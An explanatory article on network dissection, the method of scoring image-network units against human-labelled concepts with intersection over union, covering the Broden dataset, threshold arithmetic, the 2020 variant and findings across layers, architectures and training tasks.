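# Network dissection: matching hidden units to human-labelled concepts in vision models, and whether it can be applied to time series

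## What is network dissection and what question did it set out to answer?

Network dissection is a method for naming what the internal parts of an image-recognition network respond to. For each part, it finds the places in many pictures where that part is most active, compares them with regions that have labels such as "lamp", "wood" or "striped", and names the part after the label that fits best. Bau, Zhou and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) introduced the method in *Network Dissection* (2017).

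One of the first examples is a unit that is most active on table lamps. It is unit 13 in the last convolutional layer of a network built to the AlexNet design, an early deep image classifier. The network was trained only to name the kind of place in a photograph, such as a bedroom, a restaurant or a street. Its training set held 2.4 million photographs in 205 scene categories, and none of the labels mentioned lamps.

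Researchers had spotted units like this before 2017 by looking at pictures. Network dissection measures how closely the active region of unit 13 matches the region that lamps occupy, across a collection of labelled images, and does the same for every other concept in the collection. Researchers can then count the units that match a concept in one network and compare the count with another network's.

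### How a network turns an image into activation maps

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The first convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small grid of weights learned in training. The network places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each value in the patch by the corresponding weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple function that typically turns negative results into zero. It then shifts the filter and repeats these steps until it has covered the whole image. The results form a coarser grid called the activation map. A large value in the map means that the patch at that position fits the filter well.

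In this literature, a unit is one such filter together with its output, which is a single channel of the layer. The filter applies the same weights at every position, so a unit has one value per position in a picture, and we can ask *where* it is active. Terms vary between authors. Cho, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Deep Temporal Neural Networks by Selective Visualization of Internally Activated Nodes*, call the whole map a "channel" and use "node" for one value inside it.

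Later layers work the same way, except that their filters take the maps of the layer below as input instead of the pixels. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) studied a scene network in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. Its first layer has 96 units with maps of 55 by 55 positions, and its fifth has 256 units with maps of 13 by 13. The receptive field, the part of the input that can influence a unit's value at one position, also grows with each layer. After the first layer and its pooling step, which shrinks the maps, it is 19 pixels on a side, enough for an edge or a patch of colour. After the fifth layer, it is 195 pixels on a side.

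Those figures follow from the architecture and give only an upper limit. Zhou and colleagues also measured the region that matters in practice. They took the images that activated a unit most strongly, covered a square of 11 by 11 pixels at about 5,000 places in each, and recorded how much the unit's activation changed. For units near the top of the network, the region that affected activation averaged 72 pixels on a side, which is well under half the theoretical width but still large enough to contain an object. The layers above the last convolutional layer combine all the maps into one score per scene category, and the network outputs the category with the highest score.

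The same arithmetic applies to a signal over time, with one dimension fewer and a stretch of time as the receptive field. For example, a filter with the weights −1, 2, −1 fits over the five-sample signal 0, 0, 3, 0, 0 in three positions, and the sums are −3, 6 and −3. Setting negative values to zero gives the activation map 0, 6, 0. This unit responds to isolated peaks, and its map shows when the peak occurred. *Time Series Classification from Scratch with Deep Neural Networks* (2016) uses this reading, with one activation for each filter at each "temporal location".

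### One label for the input, or one for each position

In network dissection, a concept is any property that people can name and label in the data, such as an object, a part of an object, a material or a colour. The labels come in two levels of detail.

The scene network was trained on labels that apply to a whole photograph, such as "bedroom". A segmentation label marks which pixels show a concept, such as the pixels of a lamp in the bedroom. The equivalent for a signal is a per-timepoint label, which marks when something is happening, for example which samples of a heart recording belong to a heartbeat.

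Suppose photographs were labelled only by whether they contain a lamp. A unit that responds to lamps would be more active on the photographs with lamps than on the rest, but so would a unit that responds to bedside tables, because lamps tend to stand on them. As long as the two objects keep appearing together, adding more photographs would not help distinguish the units. An outline of the lamp would, because the lamp unit is active inside it and the table unit is active just below it. The problem is worse for signals. Nearly every recording of a healthy heart contains both the tall spike of each beat and the lower wave that follows it, so a label on the whole recording does not help distinguish a spike unit from a wave unit.

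Most labels in the dataset behind the 2017 method outline a region of the image, but texture and scene labels cover the whole image. For those two categories, where a unit activates does little to help distinguish one explanation of the unit from another.

### From human readers to a labelled dataset

The idea of naming units grew out of the 2014 study, which appeared at a conference in 2015. Zhou and colleagues chose scenes because scenes have obvious parts. A bedroom consists of a bed, a lamp, walls and so on, whereas it is unclear which parts of a dog or a face are useful to a classifier. As a first check, they took photographs that the network classified correctly and deleted the outlined objects one by one, always choosing the object whose removal least reduced the score for the correct class, until the network misclassified the image. The bed remained at the end in 87% of bedroom photographs,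 and the paintings remained in 81% of art gallery photographs.

They then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to interpret the units. Each worker saw the 60 images that most strongly activated a unit, cropped to the active region. The worker described what the images had in common, marked those that did not fit, and sorted the description into one of six levels, from simple elements and colours up to whole scenes. Three planted images that did not belong tested whether workers were paying attention. A unit's precision was the share of images that fitted its description, and around 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%.

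Near the top of the network, many descriptions named objects. Fifteen units responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, each to a different type of lamp. Of the 256 units there, 115 did not detect objects, and the authors acknowledged that the network might combine objects with textures or other kinds of feature. The number of units that detected an object correlated at 0.54 with how often it occurs in scene photographs and at 0.84 with how useful it is for telling scenes apart, so the objects the network detects are largely the ones that help with its task.

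One strength of reading units by hand is that workers could write whatever they saw, but the process is slow. AlexNet has 1,376 convolutional units, so reading each one once, with 60 images per unit, means looking at more than 82,000 pictures. ResNet-152, a much deeper network that the MIT group wanted to study next, has over 2,000 units in one late layer. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) call human evaluation "not scalable" to networks of that size in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended account of the method. MIT News described the cost as prohibitive in *Peering into neural networks*, published when the method came out.

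The 2017 method therefore replaced the human reader with a dataset in which people had already labelled the concepts. In *Network Dissection*, a short post on his website, Bau (2017) gave a second motive besides cost: "the first step towards improving something is to measure it". Visualisations of a unit still need somebody to interpret them. With a score, the human judgement comes earlier, when people decide which concepts to label and where to draw the outlines.

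To score interpretability, Bau and colleagues define it as the degree to which a network's internal representation aligns with concepts that humans can interpret. In the ideal case, every unit in a layer would match exactly one concept. They did not expect to find this, because earlier work had shown that a concept often lines up with several units together, so they aimed to see how far a real network departs from the ideal. The definition does not depend on accuracy, so two networks can classify equally well and differ widely in interpretability. The score also depends on the list of concepts, so a unit with a clear role scores badly if nobody labelled the thing it responds to.

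The measurement has three steps:

1. Collect a broad set of visual concepts that people have labelled in images. The 2017 collection, named Broden, has 1,197.
2. Run the images through the network and record every unit's activation map.
3. Measure, for each pair of unit and concept, how well the unit's most active regions overlap the labelled ones.

Network dissection was meant to test whether readable units reflect anything real about how a network organises its information. If almost any mixture of units would look just as meaningful to a person hunting for patterns, the names given to single units would be what the paper calls a "chimera". The method was also meant to show which architectures and training tasks produce more readable units.

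The authors compare their three steps with the way neuroscientists characterise single neurons, and cite recordings from the human brain by Quiroga and colleagues (2005). Such recordings, from patients with electrodes implanted for severe neurological disorders, found cells that seemed to respond only to pictures of one particular celebrity. These are popularly called "Jennifer Aniston neurons", and an older name is "grandmother neurons". MIT News reported that many neuroscientists instead think such a cell is one of many that fire together for the actress, and that it probably also belongs to other groups that fire for things nobody has tested. A network is easier to study than a brain, because a researcher can record every unit on every picture and can switch units off. But tests on a network can also leave things out. Broden has no label for the corner of a room, so a unit that responds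 to corners would go unnamed or be given some other name.

### Three claims about a unit

"Unit 13 is a lamp detector" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

1. The unit responds where the concept is. Its activation is high on lamps and low elsewhere.
2. The unit represents the concept. It stands for lamps, and not for something that merely goes with lamps in photographs, such as a bright patch that is wider at the bottom.
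3. The network uses the unit for that purpose. Later layers draw on the unit's value, as a sign of a lamp, when they compute the score for "bedroom".

Overlap with labelled regions is direct evidence only of what a unit responds to. A unit could match lamps closely while the later layers give its output almost no weight. Or the later layers could rely heavily on its output as a measure of brightness, and the unit could match lamps only because they are the most common bright objects indoors.

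The MIT group knew this, and their project page described readable units as "just a hint" about how networks work. Three years later, in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) asked whether a unit's activation on trees is a spurious correlation or has a causal role. One of their examples shows how hard it is to tell what a unit represents from what it responds to. A network trained on 365 kinds of scene had categories such as "airfield", "hangar" and "runway" but no label for aeroplanes, and its unit 150 responded to aeroplanes. They tested the unit on ImageNet, a separate collection of object photographs, where a simple threshold on its peak activation distinguished airliners and warplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy (guessing would give 50%). That is good evidence that the response holds up outside the original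 scenes. But photographs of airliners also tend to contain runways and sky, so the test narrows the possible explanations without ruling out that the unit responds to those surroundings.

Researchers disagree about how much more "represents" should require. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), the philosopher Timo Freiesleben holds that part of a model represents a concept if it is active on instances of the concept and if removing or altering it changes the concept's role in the prediction. That definition requires evidence of use, and he doubts that single units generally meet it. Neuroscientists are often less strict. According to *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, a statistical correlation underlies nearly every use of the word in their field. The disagreement over what units represent is therefore partly about the word's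 definition, but experiments can test response and use separately without settling that definition.

All three claims make as much sense for a network that reads heart recordings or machine sensor data, whose units also have activation maps. But the first claim depends on labels that mark where a concept is, and Cho and colleagues judged in 2020 that network dissection does not apply to most time series because they lack such labels. It is still unclear what could replace the labels and how much anyone could then claim about a unit.

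## How is a unit scored against a concept?

Researchers treat a unit as a crude tool for outlining one thing in images, and score it on how well it outlines each concept. The collections of outlined images available in 2017 each covered only some kinds of concept, so Bau and his co-authors merged five of them into Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset.

### The labels in Broden

Bau (2021) reports in his doctoral thesis, *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks*, that the collection has more than 60,000 images. The labels fall into six categories.

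| Category | Classes | Source of the labels | Average images per class | What one label covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | ADE | 38 | The whole image |
| Object | 584 | ADE, Pascal-Context | 491 | An outlined region |
| Part | 234 | ADE, Pascal-Part | 854 | An outlined region |
| Material | 32 | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 | An outlined region |
| Texture | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset | 140 | The whole image |
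| Colour | 11 | Computed from the pixels | 59,250 | Individual pixels |

ADE consists of scene photographs in which people outlined the objects and their parts. Pascal-Context and Pascal-Part add outlines to an older set of photographs, OpenSurfaces marks what surfaces are made of, and the Describable Textures Dataset sorts images under words such as "swirly". A program labelled the colours by giving every pixel one of eleven common names, following work by van de Weijer and colleagues (2009) on how people classify colours.

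The collections often use different names for the same thing. Network Dissection merged labels that share a synonym, so that each class corresponds to one English word, but barred 29 synonyms as too general, such as "machine" for "car". It also ignored words for position, such as "left" and "top", and dropped every label with fewer than ten images. One pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel that Pascal-Part marks as "left front cat leg" counts in Broden as "cat", "leg" and "black". A unit that responds only to cats' legs gets a lower score for "leg" because that label also covers all the other legs in the collection.

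The six class counts add up to 1,376, but the paper gives 1,197 concepts and does not explain the difference. Some words belong to two categories, and counting them once may explain part of the gap. For example, a chart in Bau's thesis lists "skyscraper" under both objects and scenes.

Scene and texture labels cover the whole image, so a unit active on the top quarter of every "street" picture and nowhere else would score 0.25 for "street". A unit active only on the bottom quarter would get the same score, although the first might be responding to sky and the second to tarmac. Scene scores are also based on few pictures, an average of 38 per class compared with 1,703 per material.

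### From activation maps to a score

The procedure needs a trained network and one pass of the images through it, with no further training:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation map for each.
2. Pool all the unit's values, from every position in every image, and find the threshold T that only 0.5% of them exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the label mask, the grid that marks which pixels show the concept.
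4. Turn the enlarged map into a binary mask, with 1 where the value is at least T and 0 elsewhere.
5. Count the pixels that lie in both the unit's mask and the concept's mask, and the pixels that lie in at least one of them. Add up each count over the images and divide the first total by the second.
6. Repeat step 5 for every concept and keep the concept with the highest result. If it exceeds 0.04, call the unit a detector for that concept.

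Scoring the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet against every concept involves more than 300,000 unit-concept pairs. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) report that this takes about 40 minutes.

Step 2 sets each unit's threshold from that unit's own values because units differ in scale. One unit may reach 5 at most and another 500, so the same fixed cut-off would not suit both. With the 0.5% rule, every unit has about the same total active area, and no unit can improve its score by being active everywhere. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, a map has 169 positions, so 0.5% is less than one position per image on average. A unit that is active over several positions in some images must therefore be inactive in many others. The drawback is that every value below T counts as off, including moderate activations that later layers may use.

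Step 3 is necessary because the maps are coarse. AlexNet takes images of 227 by 227 pixels and ends up with maps of 13 by 13, so each position stands for a block of roughly 17 by 17 pixels. Each recorded value is placed at the centre of its receptive field, and bilinear interpolation fills in the pixels between with weighted averages of the nearest values. For example, if three neighbouring positions in a row have the values 0, 8 and 0, and three new points go between each pair, the row becomes 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 6, 4, 2, 0. With T = 6, three of the nine points are active. If the peak were 6.5, only the peak would be active, because the points beside it would be about 4.9. The active share of the enlarged maps is therefore close to 0.5%, but not exactly 0.5%.

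The enlargement method slightly affects the results. CSAILVision's *NetDissect Lite*, a faster version of the code, uses a quicker method and comes with a warning that its results differ slightly from the original's. No method can restore detail that the map never had. An active region made from blocks of 17 pixels cannot follow the thin stem of a lamp, so even a unit that responded only to lamps would not match the concept perfectly.

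### The formula and the images it covers

The score in step 5 is the intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

Here x is an image, M(x) is the set of pixels where the unit is active, and L(x) is the set of pixels labelled with the concept. The vertical bars stand for the number of pixels in a set, and both sums run over images. An IoU of 1 means the two sets are identical in every image, and 0 means they never overlap.

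The formula adds up the overlaps and the combined areas across all images, then divides the total overlap by the total combined area. Suppose the unit and the concept overlap on 900 pixels in one image and together cover 1,000, while in a second image the concept is absent but the unit is active on 9,000 pixels. The score is 900/10,000, or 0.09, whereas averaging the two images' scores, 0.9 and 0, would give 0.45. A unit therefore scores much lower if it is active over large areas where the concept is absent, and a close match in a few images is not enough for a high score.

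Bau and his co-authors sum only over Broden images that have at least one label from the concept's own category. They score "lamp" on images with object labels and "swirly" on images with texture labels. They do this because a picture from the Describable Textures Dataset, for example, has texture and colour labels but no object labels. If it contained a lamp and a lamp unit was active there, the formula would treat the active pixels as an error.

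This restriction applies by category rather than by concept, so it only partly removes the problem. Object labels come from both ADE and Pascal-Context. If only one of these collections labels a certain kind of object, images from the other still enter the sums, and a unit that correctly responds to the object in those images gets a lower score.

A unit can exceed 0.04 for several concepts. The paper keeps only the best one, then counts the different concepts matched in a layer as its unique detectors, so ten lamp units in one layer count as one unique detector. A sample script in Bau and colleagues' repository instead keeps the best concept in each of the six categories, so a unit that exceeds 0.04 for both "road" and "grid" counts once among the object detectors and once among the texture detectors. Comparing published counts therefore requires knowing which rule each one used.

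*Network Dissection* uses 0.04 as a working cut-off. It reports that other cut-offs change the number of detectors in every network but not the ranking of the networks, and Zhou and colleagues repeat this in the extended account. The stable ranking is a good reason to trust comparisons between networks, but it is less help in judging whether a particular unit's label is justified. Critics have argued that 0.04 is too low for that purpose.

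### A worked example

For example, a unit might be active on 5,000 pixels in a set of labelled images where lamps cover 20,000 pixels, with 3,000 pixels in both groups. The union is 5,000 + 20,000 − 3,000 = 22,000 pixels, so the intersection over union (IoU) is 3,000/22,000, or about 0.14.

The score is low even though lamps make up 60% of the unit's active area and only 2% of all pixels. This is because the unit misses most of the lamp area, covering only 3,000 of the 20,000 lamp pixels, or 15%. It is active on only 5,000 pixels, so it could not have covered more than 25%. If all 5,000 had been on lamps, the IoU would have been 5,000/20,000 = 0.25, so the actual score is a little over half of the highest one possible.

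A much smaller overlap of 962 pixels is enough to exceed the cut-off of 0.04. At that point only 19% of the unit's active area is lamp, but the unit still counts as a lamp detector as long as no other concept scores higher.

Most published scores are in the range where this kind of reading matters. The thesis's examples from AlexNet's last convolutional layer include a "road" unit that scores 0.16 and a "car" unit that scores 0.14. The project page by Bau and his co-authors shows ResNet-152 units with scores between 0.087 and 0.293. According to Zhou and colleagues, the best bus and aeroplane detectors in ResNet and DenseNet, both very deep networks, score above 0.25.

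### What scores are possible

The example generalises. The limits below are arithmetic worked out from the formula and do not come from the papers.

Suppose a unit is active on a fraction q of the pixels and the concept covers a larger fraction p. The IoU is highest when the whole active region lies inside the concept. The intersection is then q and the union is p, so the IoU cannot exceed q/p. If the unit's activity were unrelated to the concept, the overlap would be pq on average, and the IoU would be about pq/(p + q − pq). With q = 0.005, the fraction set by the 2017 threshold, these formulas give the following values.

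| Share of pixels the concept covers (p) | Highest possible IoU | IoU if unit and concept are unrelated | Share of the active area that must lie on the concept to reach 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.0025 | 8% |
| 2% | 0.25 | 0.0040 | 19% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.0046 | 42% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.0048 | 81% |
| 20% | 0.025 | 0.0049 | Out of reach |

If a concept covers more than 12.5% of the pixels, no unit can reach an IoU of 0.04 with it, even if the unit is active only inside the concept. When the concept is smaller than the active region, the best possible IoU is p/q, the concept's area divided by the region's, so no unit can reach 0.04 for a concept that covers less than 0.02% of the pixels either.

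The third column never rises above 0.005 for concepts of any size, so a score of 0.04 is at least eight times what an unrelated unit would get. But exceeding an unrelated unit's score is a weak test, because almost every unit is related to something in a photograph. A unit that responds to bedside tables is somewhat related to lamps, and one that responds to the upper edge of pictures is somewhat related to ceilings. The procedure also picks the best match among 1,197 concepts, so a unit with no clear role has many chances to match one partially.

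The last column shows that the same cut-off is easier to meet for small concepts than for large ones. If a layer has many detectors for cars and few for sky, part of the difference may come from how much of a photograph cars and sky usually fill.

The size of a concept's region also affects which name a unit gets. Suppose a unit is active on 5,000 pixels, all of them on beds, and beds cover 20,000 pixels. Its IoU with "bed" is 0.25. Suppose 2,500 of the active pixels are also on headboards, which cover 3,000 pixels in the same images. The union for "headboard" is then 5,500 pixels, and the IoU is about 0.45. The unit therefore gets the name "headboard", although all of its active area is on beds and only half is on headboards. The name goes to the concept whose region best matches the active region in place and size, which may not be the concept that best describes everything the unit responds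 to.

These limits are approximate, because q is 0.5% over the whole of Broden but can differ in the images included in the sums for one category. This is clearest for textures, which have 47 classes averaging 140 images each, so at most about 6,600 images, roughly a tenth of the collection, have texture labels. A unit active only on those images would be active on about 5% of their pixels, ten times the nominal share, which would change the limits on its texture scores.

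The limits hold much more closely for colours. Every image has colour labels, so the sums run over the whole collection and q stays near 0.005. Each pixel is assigned one of eleven colours, so p averages 9%, and a colour of average frequency can reach an IoU of at most about 0.055. Under the 2017 settings, a colour that covers more than an eighth of the pixels cannot have any detectors.

### The 2020 version: labels from another network

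In 2020, Bau and colleagues used the top 1% of a unit's activations instead of the top 0.5%. They replaced Broden with held-out images from the scene dataset on which the network had trained, which has 36,500 such images. They obtained the masks from a segmentation network, which predicts the concepts present at each pixel, instead of from people. They wrote the score as the probability that a randomly chosen pixel is both active and labelled with the concept, divided by the probability that it is at least one of the two. For images of equal size, this is the same quantity as before.

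The 2020 settings keep the cut-off at 4%, so the new threshold makes the test easier for most concepts. With q = 0.01, a concept can cover up to a quarter of the pixels and still reach a score of 0.04. An unrelated unit can now score close to 0.01, so the cut-off is only about four times that score instead of eight. In the lamp example, the share of the active area that must be lamp falls from 19% to 12%. Detector counts from the 2017 and 2020 settings are therefore not comparable, even for the same network.

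Bau added a segmentation network to the method so that he could also examine the units of generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce realistic new pictures from random numbers. Nobody has outlined the objects in these pictures, so the segmentation network does it.

Machine-made labels have advantages for ordinary classifiers too. Researchers can examine a network on any number of images of the kind it was built for, without paying anyone to draw outlines. Every image also receives predictions in every category, so the sums no longer need to be restricted to some of the images, and q is the same for all concepts.

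The list of concepts grew to 1,825, although the paper's own breakdown of 335 objects, 1,452 parts, 25 materials and 11 colours adds up to 1,823. To find units that specialise in part of an object, the paper took the rectangle around each object and defined its top, bottom, left and right halves as four additional classes. These halves, which nobody had named as parts, make up 1,340 of the 1,452 parts. Without them, the list has fewer than 500 concepts, well below Broden's 1,197. The list also includes no scenes or textures.

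The artificial halves can be useful labels even when they miss what makes a unit distinctive. Unit 208 in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, another image classifier, received the label "person top". Bau's thesis describes the unit as specific to people wearing hats and notes that it does not respond strongly to people without them. The label gives the right area of the image, but the list has no concept for a person wearing a hat.

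A more serious risk is that the segmentation network makes mistakes. Its mean IoU against human labels was 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. If a unit matched the human outlines of an object perfectly, its IoU with the predicted outlines would equal the segmentation network's IoU for that object, which averages only 23.4% across objects. Label errors can therefore greatly lower a good unit's score. Because these figures are averages, the loss will be small for some concepts and severe for others.

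Errors in the segmentation network can also raise a unit's score. That network learned from photographs of scenes, as the classifier did, and both may rely on the same clues. If the segmentation network labels a bright vase as a lamp and a unit in the classifier also responds to the vase, the two overlap there and the unit's score for "lamp" rises. With human outlines, the same response would have lowered the score. A high "lamp" score in the 2020 version therefore shows that the unit's responses match the segmentation network's output, and how strongly this suggests that the unit detects lamps depends on how accurately that network finds them.

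The aeroplane unit that Bau and colleagues studied had an IoU of only 9.0% with the predicted aeroplanes, but its success on ImageNet did not depend on the segmentation network's labels. A check independent of those labels is harder to find for generated images. The segmentation network also becomes unreliable on unrealistic images, and the thesis shows two GAN units associated with such images.

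## What did the method find in vision networks?

The MIT group compared layers, network designs, training tasks and stages of training by counting unique detectors, which are the different concepts matched by at least one unit in a layer. The networks it studied date from 2012 to 2018. Most comparisons use Broden and the 2017 settings. The VGG-16 figures use the 2020 settings, so they are only comparable with one another.

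### Colours early, objects late

Bau and his co-authors dissected all five convolutional layers of two copies of AlexNet, one trained to classify scenes and one trained to classify the objects in ImageNet photographs. In both networks, colours and textures dominate the first two layers, and more detectors for objects and parts appear in the fifth.

A similar progression appeared when people described the scene network's units in their own words. Zhou and colleagues sorted the units by the kind of thing described, using only those whose descriptions other people had confirmed. The table counts units rather than distinct concepts, so ten lamp units count as ten.

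| Layer | Units | Confirmed descriptions | Colour | Texture | Material | Part | Object | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 45 | 53 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 4 |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 44 | 64 | 2 | 13 | 109 | 15 |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 19 | 72 | 9 | 17 | 127 | 14 |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 12 | 23 | 8 | 16 | 114 | 21 |

People saw colours in 63% of the described units in the first layer and 6% in the fifth. The share in which they saw objects rose from 4% to 59% over the same layers, with most of the rise by the third layer, where the share was already 44%.

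In 2020, Bau and colleagues counted the concepts matched by units in VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers trained on 365 kinds of scene. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The units two layers earlier matched 28 object classes, 25 parts, 9 materials and 8 colours. The number of object classes therefore peaks in the last layer, and the number of parts peaks slightly before it. Both layers have 512 units and maps of 14 by 14 positions, so neither width nor resolution explains the difference.

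The architecture of a convolutional network partly forces this order, because a first-layer unit receives too small a patch of the image to respond to a whole bed. But the architecture doesn't require individual units to detect objects in any layer.

### The aeroplane unit

The aeroplane detector described earlier, unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, has an IoU of 9.0% with aeroplanes but a balanced accuracy of 85.6% on ImageNet. The two figures differ so much because IoU depends on the outline of the active region, while the ImageNet test uses only the unit's highest value in the picture.

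Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of aeroplane pictures above the threshold and the share of other pictures below it. It gives both groups equal weight, although only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are aeroplanes. If both shares were 85.6% and all classes were equally common, about 84 other pictures would exceed the threshold for every aeroplane picture that did. The unit is therefore good evidence that the network distinguishes aeroplanes from other things, but a high value for a single picture is weak evidence that it shows an aeroplane.

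More than one unit in this layer matches aeroplanes, and more than one matches heads. Having many units for a concept does not mean they match it well. In ResNet-152, Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.08 between the number of units that detect an object and their average IoU.

### Architectures and the size of the layer

When Zhou and colleagues compared the last convolutional layers of five architectures, ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. They concluded that deeper architectures seem to be more interpretable. However, the five also differ in many other ways, including the number of units in the last convolutional layer.

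Layer size affects the count because each unit adds at most one concept. AlexNet's 256 units cannot match more than 256 concepts, whereas a layer of 2,048 units could in principle match all 1,197 in Broden. Dividing the count by the number of units puts VGG first, but this ratio favours small layers. A layer of 2,048 units can never score above 58%, because Broden has only 1,197 concepts. Zhou and colleagues prefer the raw count as a measure of how varied the concepts are, but acknowledge that it might favour large networks.

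They also tested width directly. They removed AlexNet's fully connected layers, which combine all the maps near the end of the network, tripled the last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units, and computed the class scores from the average of each map. Accuracy on scenes fell by about half a percentage point, but the layer had many more unique detectors. Tripling most of the earlier layers as well gave those layers more detectors, with accuracy about half a point above the standard network's.

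Widening the last layer further, to 1,024 and then 2,048 units, did not significantly increase the count. The authors suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that more concepts would not help it classify scenes. The limits on possible IoU scores could also be responsible.

The step from 256 to 768 units also changed the layers above, so width may not explain the whole gain. The later steps show that adding units does not always add concepts. Separating the effects of depth and width would require comparing ResNet-152 with an AlexNet widened to the same number of units.

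### Training tasks and the choice of concepts

Networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet's objects. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to scenes being made up of several objects.

The lower count for ImageNet networks may also partly reflect the choice of concepts in Broden. Many of its object labels come from ADE's photographs of scenes, which suit a scene network. ImageNet, by contrast, has more than a hundred classes for breeds of dog. If a network had separate units for terriers, spaniels and poodles, they would probably all match Broden's label "dog" and add only one concept to the count.

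Zhou and colleagues also dissected 12 self-supervised networks, which learn from tasks that need no human labels. One network reassembled shuffled pieces of a picture, another put video frames in order, and another predicted the sounds that accompany a scene. Nearly all were based on AlexNet. The self-supervised networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors, and none had as many unique detectors as AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene.

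The training task affected which concepts appeared. A network trained to add colour to grey pictures had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its input contained no colour. The sound network had some detectors for objects and parts, perhaps because people and cars are common sources of sound.

The same group also trained a small ResNet from scratch to help generate descriptions of photographs, using five human-written captions per image. This time, many object detectors appeared in the last convolutional layer. Captions mention objects, so this fits the idea that units tend to match concepts useful for the task.

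But object units can also appear without labels or captions. Bau and colleagues dissected a GAN that had learned to generate pictures of kitchens. In one of its middle layers, 19 units matched objects, 41 matched parts, six matched colours and one matched a material. A generator has to produce ovens and chairs in plausible places, which may require more information about objects than ordering video frames does.

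### How detectors develop and change

Zhou and colleagues dissected saved copies of the scene-trained AlexNet from different points in training to see when detectors appear. Object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each, or roughly one pass through the 2.4 million training photographs. The full training run was 300,000 steps, or about 32 passes.

Units in the last convolutional layer did not generally become texture or material detectors before they became object detectors. Some changed from detecting one object to detecting another. Two first detected roads, and later one detected cars and the other aeroplanes. The network may have learned to detect the usual surroundings of these objects before the objects themselves, although two examples cannot establish a general pattern.

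The group also retrained the network under different conditions:

- **Random starting weights:** Three repeats from different starting weights reached similar numbers of detectors and almost the same accuracy, about 50.0%. The total therefore does not depend much on chance, although a given unit need not have the same role in every run.
- **Dropout:** This technique randomly switches off units during training to reduce overfitting. Without it, the network had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors, and its accuracy was 49.2%.
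- **Batch normalisation:** This technique rescales activations during training. It raised accuracy to 50.5% but greatly reduced the number of detectors, a result that bears on whether single units are special.

Fine-tuning, or training an existing network further on a new task, changed the labels of nearly half the units. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an AlexNet trained on ImageNet to recognize scenes, 139 of the 256 units (54%) in the last convolutional layer kept their concept. When they fine-tuned a scene network on ImageNet, 135 units (53%) did.

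When a unit changed concept, the new concept often had some visual similarity to the old one. Of the 117 units that changed when the ImageNet network learned to recognise scenes, 47 moved to a concept with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture, 18 to one with a similar colour and 13 to a similar type of object. The other eight showed no clear similarity. One unit went from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls, and its best label in between was first "white" and then "crystalline". Two other dog units came to detect horses and cows, which are common in scene categories such as "pasture".

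The total number of object detectors fell at first and then rose as the ImageNet network learned scenes, and declined slowly as the scene network learned ImageNet. The fine-tuned networks reached almost the same accuracy as networks trained from scratch, and did so faster.

### Detector counts and accuracy on new tasks

The output of a network's last convolutional layer can serve as a general description of an image for other tasks. To test how useful these descriptions were, Bau and his co-authors trained a simple linear classifier on them to recognise human actions in photographs. The extended study repeated the test on two collections of scenes and one of objects.

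Networks with more unique object detectors tended to be more accurate on the new tasks. However, the supervised and self-supervised networks formed two separate clusters, with the supervised ones higher on both measures. Much of the correlation may therefore reflect the difference between these groups, which also differ in whether they were trained with human labels. An equally clear relation among networks trained in the same way would be stronger evidence.

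The best network for recognising actions was ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, although the same architecture trained on scenes had more object detectors. The original paper suggests that performance depends not only on the number of detectors but also on how well their concepts suit the new task. The extended study supports this explanation, because scene-trained networks did better on the scene collections and ImageNet-trained networks did better on the object collection.

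### Evidence from newer vision models

Many newer vision models are transformers. A vision transformer divides an image into patches, and in each layer the values computed for one patch can depend on all the others. Each layer produces a fixed-length list of values for every patch, so researchers can treat one position in the list as a unit and its values across the patches as that unit's activation map.

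In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) applied network dissection to a transformer, ViT-B/16, and scored its units on Broden. They measured how often a unit kept its most common label when they resampled the images, rather than how many concepts the layer matched. The average was 91.3% for the transformer, 79.2% for ResNet-50 and 27.8% for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. The original method can therefore run on a transformer, but a stable label can still be a poor match. No IoU-based count of unique detectors for a vision transformer seems to have been published, so comparisons with the older results rely on other measures.

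The progression from colours to objects also appears in transformers. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) studied four transformers, each with 12 layers of 768 units. They used CLIP-Dissect, which needs no outlines. It uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to find the word that best fits the images that activate a unit. Colours dominated the first layer, textures and materials were common in the middle layers, and objects, animals and plants became dominant later. Every patch in a transformer can draw on the whole image from the first layer, so a growing receptive field cannot be the only reason for this order.

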